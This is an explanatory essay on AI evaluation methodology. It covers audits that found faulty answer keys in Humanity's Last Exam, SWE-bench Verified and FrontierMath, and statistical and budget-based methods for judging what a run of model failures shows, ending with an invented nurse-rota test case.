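Several groups have since checked the answer key. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, used one of its agents and outside experts to review the 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the rest depended on interpretation. Phan and colleagues responded with their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers.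 The figure would have been 25% if they had counted every question to which any reviewer objected. They estimate 15.4% for the public exam as a whole. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports 16 wrong or unphysical official answers among 99 closely reviewed questions.

These figures differ partly because the reviewers used different standards. Even the lowest is large enough to matter when the best models' scores differ by only a few percentage points.

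### What happens when somebody fixes the key

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, confirming 668 as they stood, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions changed only the written explanation, which does not affect scoring, so not all 1,143 revised questions had been unfair to the models. To measure the effect on scores, they looked separately at the text questions where they had changed the problem or the answer.

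| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% |

Gemini gained 29.9 points on the revised questions and 7.8 on the whole exam. The other questions hadn't changed, so the revised ones must make up about 7.8/29.9, or 26%, of the text questions. The same calculation gives 24% to 29% for the other models.

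By the same arithmetic, Gemini scored about 48% on the questions that needed no change to the problem or answer. It scored only 19% on the faulty questions, which made them look exceptionally hard. After the corrections it scored 49% on them, so they were about as hard for Gemini as the rest. Roughly one in eight of its failures on the original exam disappeared when Zhai and colleagues repaired the questions.

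One of the revised questions was about speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each token. The second model always accepts a token if it assigns it at least as high a probability as the first model did. The question was what share of tokens the second model would accept if both models were the same. The official answer was less than 1, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. The corrected answer is exactly 1, so a model that reasoned correctly from the definition would originally have been marked wrong.

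Faulty answer keys also distort judgements about overconfidence. Phan and colleagues reported that models gave wrong answers with high confidence. They measured this by the typical gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. On the revised questions, correcting the key reduced GPT-5.2's gap from 63 to 28 points, because some of its confident answers had been correct but marked wrong.

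The corrected scores could be slightly too high. Zhai and colleagues used AI models to help find and repair faulty questions, although human experts made the final decisions. Comparing models' answers with the key tends to miss questions where a model made the same mistake as the question's author. But the 689 uncertain questions may include more errors that still lower the scores.

### The last fifth of SWE-bench Verified

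Faulty questions can also account for most of the failures on a benchmark whose questions weren't filtered using models. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the existing code, and succeeds if its fix passes tests that it can't see. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

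Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

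In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One problem was to get a program to read type hints in Python code, and its tests called a function named get_annotation, which the description never mentioned. A programmer who chose any other name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single fault, while the tests also covered two others that the original programmers had fixed at the same time. The remaining seven had various other flaws.

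If no correct solution could pass those 82 problems, a perfect programmer would solve the other 418 and score 83.6%. The best model, at 80.9%, would then be less than three points below the maximum. It failed about 95 problems, nearly one in five, and as many as 82 of those failures could have been caused by faulty tests.

A model might exceed that ceiling. OpenAI describes the flawed problems as extremely difficult or impossible, but GPT-5.2 solved 31 that the company considered almost impossible. It had apparently seen relevant material in training. In one case, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2's chain of thought included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. If all 31 are among the 82, a perfect programmer with the same knowledge could reach about 90%. A score above 84% could therefore reflect memorized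 material more than programming skill.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems that o3 had trouble with. Across the whole benchmark, 82 of 500 problems (16%) are known to be flawed. The audit also looked only for errors that make scores too low. Some of the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably may have tests so lax that they accept a wrong repair, which would make scores too high.

### A third of the errors nobody expected

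Epoch AI's FrontierMath, which is separate from its set of Erdős conjectures, contains original problems with known answers. Mathematicians wrote them to be exceptionally hard, and the hardest are in Tier 4. Epoch AI had other mathematicians do a second review of a random sample, and they found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.

Later, when models had solved 57% of the problems, Epoch AI tried to work out how many of the rest they could not solve. It knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems but allowed for errors in 10% to be cautious, and it estimated that another 20% were probably too hard for the models of the time.

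In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version followed in June. It addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Of the 350 problems, Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12. If most of these errors were serious and were in unsolved problems, they could explain everything that Epoch AI had attributed to difficulty.

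Epoch AI corrected 12 of Tier 4's original 50 problems and removed 7. A mathematician who solved every problem but was marked wrong on those 19 would have scored 62% on the original set. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best model scored about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set.

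The corrections explain very little of that rise. A score of 5% meant two or three problems out of 50, which is about 8% of the 31 sound ones. But on the uncorrected set, Astra might have stopped improving at around 62%, and people would have had good reason to think the remaining problems were beyond it. Errors in the answer key hardly matter when scores are low, but they cause most of the failures when scores are high. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which is a reason for some caution about its own model's result.

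Correcting the answer key seems to have changed the models' scores more than their rankings. Epoch AI posts in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* describe higher scores and broadly similar rankings. The models that Zhai and colleagues tested on Humanity's Last Exam also kept their order.

Not every question that all models fail is faulty. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on statistics exams with 73 multiple-choice questions and checked the key wherever at most one model had chosen the official answer. It found two wrong answers. The other questions it checked were hard, depended on a picture, or referred to another question that the model hadn't seen.

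### What filtered scores are good for

Filtering makes sense when a benchmark has become too easy to distinguish good models from better ones. By early 2025, for example, the leading models scored over 90% on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge. A little filtering can reveal the difference, as it did in the thousand-problem example. It can also expose real weaknesses. ANLI was hard for nearly every model that Phang and colleagues tested, and on its later rounds only the largest models of the DeBERTa family did better than chance.

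Researchers can also make a saturated benchmark harder without selecting questions that a particular model got wrong. *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding* (2025) reports that pairing questions, or adding more wrong answer options, predictably lowers capable models' scores on old tests.

Bowman considers filtering "unfixably broken" for building benchmarks, though useful for collecting training data, studying how models behave, and comparing the robustness of a known set of models. In a paper with Phang, he takes a milder view. They accept that filtered benchmarks can be viable, and advise researchers to test a wide range of models and not to judge a benchmark's difficulty by the models used to filter it. They also suggest filtering with several different models at once, so that no single model is put at the greatest disadvantage, but warn that disputed questions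 would still accumulate. Humanity's Last Exam fits that prediction, since its organisers filtered with models from three companies and still ended up with many doubtful answers.

Filtered benchmarks measure progress most reliably across models that were not used to filter the questions. Grok 2 scored 3.2% on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and about a year later its successor Grok 4.1 scored 19.9% on the original answer key. The organisers had used neither model as a filter, so the rise is good evidence that xAI's models improved on questions of this kind. OpenAI's models rose from 2.3% with GPT-4o to 33.4% with GPT-5.2, but this exaggerates the improvement because using GPT-4o as a filter made its score artificially low.

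A high score is easier to interpret than a low one if the model hasn't seen the answers. Phan and colleagues say that high accuracy on their exam would demonstrate expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but wouldn't show that a model can do research on its own. When a model scores low, the individual failures are more useful than the total, because a reader can check whether the official answer is right, and then whether the model lacked a fact, misread the question or made a reasoning error.

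## Designing a test whose failure is informative

Checking each failure after a test takes a long time, and it can't bring back the easy problems that a filter removed. A tester can avoid most of this work by making a few decisions before the first run.

### Stating the claim

"The model can't do this" may mean that it can't compute the answer at all, can't find it within some budget, or doesn't find it reliably. Failures alone never establish the first claim, but one verified success refutes it. The second claim needs a success rate at the stated budget, and the third needs repeated runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends measuring whether the result, the steps taken and the resources used stay the same from run to run. A system that succeeds in half its runs has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent runs, but only a 0.1% chance of succeeding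 in all ten.

A claim about a broad ability needs several tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that if different collections of problems all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should agree to some degree. If the scores don't agree, a failure on one collection is a failure at something narrower than mathematical reasoning.

The tester should also write down beforehand which result would change the verdict. If none would, the test isn't worth running. Without a written record, either side can move the limit after seeing the result, as the Sceptic did with the sorting machine.

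### Choosing and checking the problems

The tester defines a class of problems, such as all the scheduling requests an office received last year, and draws from it at random, regardless of how earlier models did on them. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used random sampling at least in part. They give the example of a no-calculator exam whose writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how it handles larger numbers.

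A tester who wants hard problems can sort the class by difficulty and draw at random within each level. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate at each level, since those rates stay the same when the mix of difficulties changes. The difficulty ratings should come from solvers other than the one under test. To check the draw, the tester can run an older model on both the sample and the rest of the class. If the older model does much worse on the sample, its past failures, or those of similar models, probably influenced which problems were chosen.

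Every problem also needs a correct answer that the checker will recognise. The First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, asked mathematicians for problems they had already solved but not published, so every problem was solvable and no model could have seen the solution. However, its second round had only ten problems and needed thirty referees to mark the answers.

Checkers can be faulty too. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems from its collection of unsolved problems because their checking programs might have missed correct solutions. A tester can guard against such faults by testing the checker on several correct answers, written in different ways, and a few wrong ones.

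If a language model does the marking, its mistakes can make differences appear where there are none. Arawjo (2026) shows in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that this can happen even when the model's marks agree substantially with those of people. The remedy is to have people mark a sample of the answers and use their marks to correct the scores. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 answers marked by people.

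### Setting the conditions

Only 32.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared models with people. Such a comparison is fair only if both have the same tools and a similar amount of time. If people often fail once they have to use the model's interface, the interface is part of the difficulty.

The time a person needs for a task is also a rough guide to how many tokens to allow the model. *More compute, more capability*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in cybersecurity and software engineering an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished an AISI cyberattack exercise that would take an expert about 20 hours with fewer than 30 million tokens.

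The tester should record success at several budgets, each perhaps ten times the one before. One long run can supply the results for all smaller budgets, but only if the model wasn't told its limit. A model with access to its remaining budget, as Astra had in the Erdős test, may pace its work to fit.

Each problem should also come in several versions of equal difficulty, because a model may handle one set of numbers or names and fail on another, as GPT-4 did with Alice's brothers and sisters. If people's scores change between versions too, the versions aren't equally difficult. The required answer format can also cause failures, so Bean and colleagues suggest testing the format separately and allowing retries.

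Finally, the tester publishes every attempt, including its prompt, cost and how it ended. Numbering the attempts in advance makes any missing ones obvious.

### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model fails all n problems in such a test. If the problems are independent random draws and the model's true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

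| Failures, with no success | Success rates still open (95%, one-sided) |
|---|---|
| 1 | up to 95% |
| 5 | up to 45% |
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 20 | up to 14% |
| 68 | up to 4.3% |
| 300 | up to 1% |

Four of the five models in Epoch AI's Erdős test solved none of the 68 conjectures, which is consistent with a success rate of up to about 4.3% for each. The fifth, Astra, solved two, for an estimated success rate of 2.9% (95% interval about 0.4% to 10%).

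Those scores alone are weak evidence that Astra is better than any particular rival. If two equally good models solve two problems between them in 136 attempts, both solutions will come from the same model about half the time. The repeated attempts are better evidence, because Astra solved problem 74 six times out of six, for less than $300 per attempt, while all four rivals failed on it.

The most common formula for error bars is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 2 in 68 it gives a range from −1% to 7%, and for 0 in 68 it gives zero with no uncertainty. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which is reliable only for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known success rates and found that even with 100 problems, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the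 time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which standard software can calculate, or a Bayesian one. For 2 in 68, the Wilson interval is 0.8% to 10%. The interval of 0.4% to 10% comes from an exact method, whose intervals tend to be slightly too wide. Arawjo also warns against using the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the results, for tests with fewer than 100 problems. Resampling 68 failures produces only failures, so the bootstrap also gives an estimate of zero with no uncertainty.

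None of these methods corrects for how the problems were chosen. Bloom picked his 68 conjectures by hand, so the 4.3% applies at best to other conjectures he would have picked the same way. The conjectures also aren't fully independent. Seven concern Sidon sets, sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and Adamczewski and Bloom say one new insight might answer all seven, though they would be surprised if it did.

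### Fifty attempts by one model

If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, fifty independent attempts have a 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%, chance of at least one success. But this calculation is valid only if 3% is the model's chance on the particular problem, and testers usually know only its average over many problems. A model that always solves 3 problems in 100 and never solves the rest also averages 3%, and fifty attempts at each problem would still solve only three. Astra's successes on the Erdős conjectures were similarly clustered.

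Attempts by one model share the same weights and usually the same prompt, so they tend to repeat the same misunderstanding. In *UpSkill*, Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026) give what they call a crude formula for how many independent attempts a set of repeated attempts is equivalent to. If the outcomes have correlation ρ, k attempts count as about k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). With a correlation of only 0.1, fifty attempts count as about 8.5. If each attempt has about a 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in fifty falls from 78% for independent attempts to 23%.

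Training can make the attempts more alike. Shah and colleagues imagine a model that gives "yes" a 70% chance of being right and "no" a 30% chance. Training that rewards accuracy on a single attempt pushes it towards always answering "yes". If the right answer is "no", five attempts by the original model have an 83% chance of including it, while a model that always says "yes" will never get it right.

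*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found a similar effect on the GSM8K word problems. A majority vote among repeated answers raised a base model's accuracy by 24%, but raised the accuracy of a version trained to reason at length by only 0.4%. The trained model's 16 answers to a question were nearly identical, so the extra ones added almost nothing, though it may also have had less room to improve.

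A tester can read the attempts to see how much they differ. On a first inspection, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among Astra's six disproofs of problem 74, while its two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same. Fifty failed attempts that all make the same mistake provide little more evidence than one. Varying the prompt, or asking for a different method each time, may produce more useful attempts.

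*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that predicting the results of a thousand attempts from twenty requires extrapolation. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has an 82% chance of showing no success in twenty attempts. If that happens, it looks the same as an impossible problem. Schaeffer and colleagues deal with this by estimating how success rates are distributed across the whole set of problems. On simulated data, their predictions of how the average success rate would improve with more attempts had about a tenth of the usual error.

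### Reading success against spending

If a model solves more problems when given a larger budget, inefficiency caused its earlier failures on those problems. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested models on seven benchmarks with far larger budgets than usual. Scores on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and a set of command-line tasks kept rising well beyond the usual budgets. If scores are still rising when a test stops, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can achieve with a larger budget.

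The slope shows how inefficient the model is. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so reaching 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens if the trend continued.

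AISI also describes cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number of successes. It usually falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once the extra money mostly prolongs runs that have already gone wrong. The budget that minimizes it is sensible for someone who wants solutions cheaply, but a tester looking for the limit of a model's ability has to spend more.

A rise can also come from guessing. If the model receives the checker's verdict on each answer, it can eventually solve a multiple-choice question by elimination. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt and excluded the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

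Small bumps in the curve may be due to chance. *PACE* (2026) measured a planning system's success rate at ten budgets, with 100 tasks at each. The system reached 14% at the largest budget, but its success rate dipped at two of the smaller ones. With 100 tasks, the 95% interval around 14% runs from 8.5% to 22%, so those dips could easily be chance.

If the score stays flat as the budget grows, the model may lack the ability, the problem may be faulty, or even the largest budget may be far too small. *Claw-Eval* (2026) reports a case where a tester could easily have stopped too soon. On 161 tasks, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning budget from low to medium lifted its score only from 32.3% to 34.2%, but the high setting lifted it to 55.9%. For GPT-5.4, going from low to high raised the score only from 57.8% to 60.2%.

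A tester can test whether a problem is faulty by submitting a known correct solution through the model's own interface. If the checker rejects it, the model's failure is not evidence about its ability. An open problem has no known solution to submit, so the tester can't rule out that the problem is faulty.

How a run ended helps show whether the budget was too small. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave AI agents 5 million tokens per run, and in 39 of 60 runs the agent declared the task complete. One agent treated its job as having 49 items when there were millions, and submitted 49 answers with nearly 4.95 million tokens left, so a larger budget wouldn't have helped it. But some agents improved substantially when the researchers removed the limit.

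Smaller versions of a problem can show how much budget the full version needs. If a model needs 10 cents for a puzzle with four pieces, $1 for five and $10 for six, it will probably need about $1,000 for eight, so failure on the eight-piece puzzle with a $50 budget is no surprise. Hints can serve the same purpose. If a model succeeds for $10 with a hint that cuts its search a thousandfold, it may need up to $10,000 without the hint.

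Lack of ability becomes the best explanation when a model fails on a sound problem even though it has the method, enough room to write the answer, and far more budget than smaller versions of the problem suggest it needs. That conclusion still applies only to the conditions tested. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that many more tokens hardly helped one model on a set of cybersecurity tasks, in experiments with limits of 2.5 and 5 million tokens. In AISI's cyber tests, about 8% of tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The tasks and models differed, but a success rate that stays flat up to 5 million tokens may still rise with a larger budget.

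Some curves level off. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model AISI tested stopped improving within the usual budget. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found a plateau for models from every period it studied, but newer models could use more tokens before they reached it. A budget that was large enough for an older model may therefore be too small for a newer one.

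### An invented case: the nurses' rota

Suppose a ward manager asks a model for a weekly rota for eight nurses. The model puts one nurse on a day shift straight after a night shift, which the rules forbid. The manager, who makes such rotas every week, concludes that the model can't solve a simple scheduling problem. A colleague decides to test this.

The colleague restates the complaint as a precise claim, that the model can't make valid rotas for this hospital for $10 each, and plans to test it on 60 requests. If the model succeeds at most once, the 95% interval for its success rate will lie below 10%, which will support the claim. If it succeeds 59 or 60 times, the interval will lie above 90%, and the colleague will call the model reliable. Any number of successes in between will mean that the claim is false but the model needs checking.

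The hospital has 400 old requests on file, and the colleague draws 60 at random. The manager's request isn't among the 400, since it drew attention only because the model failed on it. A scheduling program finds that four of the 60 requests have no valid rota because the nurses' wishes conflict, so the colleague draws four replacements. The program finds a rota for each of the final 60 requests and for the manager's, and the checker accepts every rota.

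Twelve ward managers then do five requests each, working from plain text without scheduling software, with at most 30 minutes per request. They produce valid rotas for 51 of the 60 requests, a success rate of 85%, with an interval of 74% to 92%. The uncertainty is a little larger than this interval suggests because each manager did five requests. The model works from the same text, also without scheduling software, and starts over at each budget.

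| Budget per request | Valid rotas out of 60 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 3 | 2% to 14% |
| $1 | 14 | 14% to 35% |
| $10 | 41 | 56% to 79% |
| $100 | 44 | 61% to 83% |

The manager's original chat cost about 10 cents. At that price the model fails about 95% of the time, so the manager saw a typical result, but that result gave almost no evidence of what the model could do for $10. The colleague also writes six versions of the original request, with different names and a different order of rules, and runs each ten times at $10. The model succeeds four to seven times on each version, so the wording doesn't seem to matter much.

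At $10 the model is probably worse than the managers. They solved 14 requests that it failed, and it solved four that they failed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 3% of the time.

Raising the budget from $10 to $100 produced only three more rotas, so the colleague looks at the 16 requests that the model still failed. The program has solved all of them, so the requests aren't faulty. The model handed in its rota with most of the money unspent in 13 of these runs, so a higher limit alone probably wouldn't help. The colleague then adds a hint to fill the night shifts first, and the model solves 11 of the 16 for $10 each. In those 11 cases the model could do the work but hadn't found a good method.

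The colleague publishes all 316 attempts and concludes that the manager's claim is false. For $10, the model makes a valid rota for about 68% of this hospital's requests (probably between 56% and 79%). Someone still has to check each rota. For the last five requests, the colleague can't yet say whether the model lacks an ability or needs a better hint or a larger budget.
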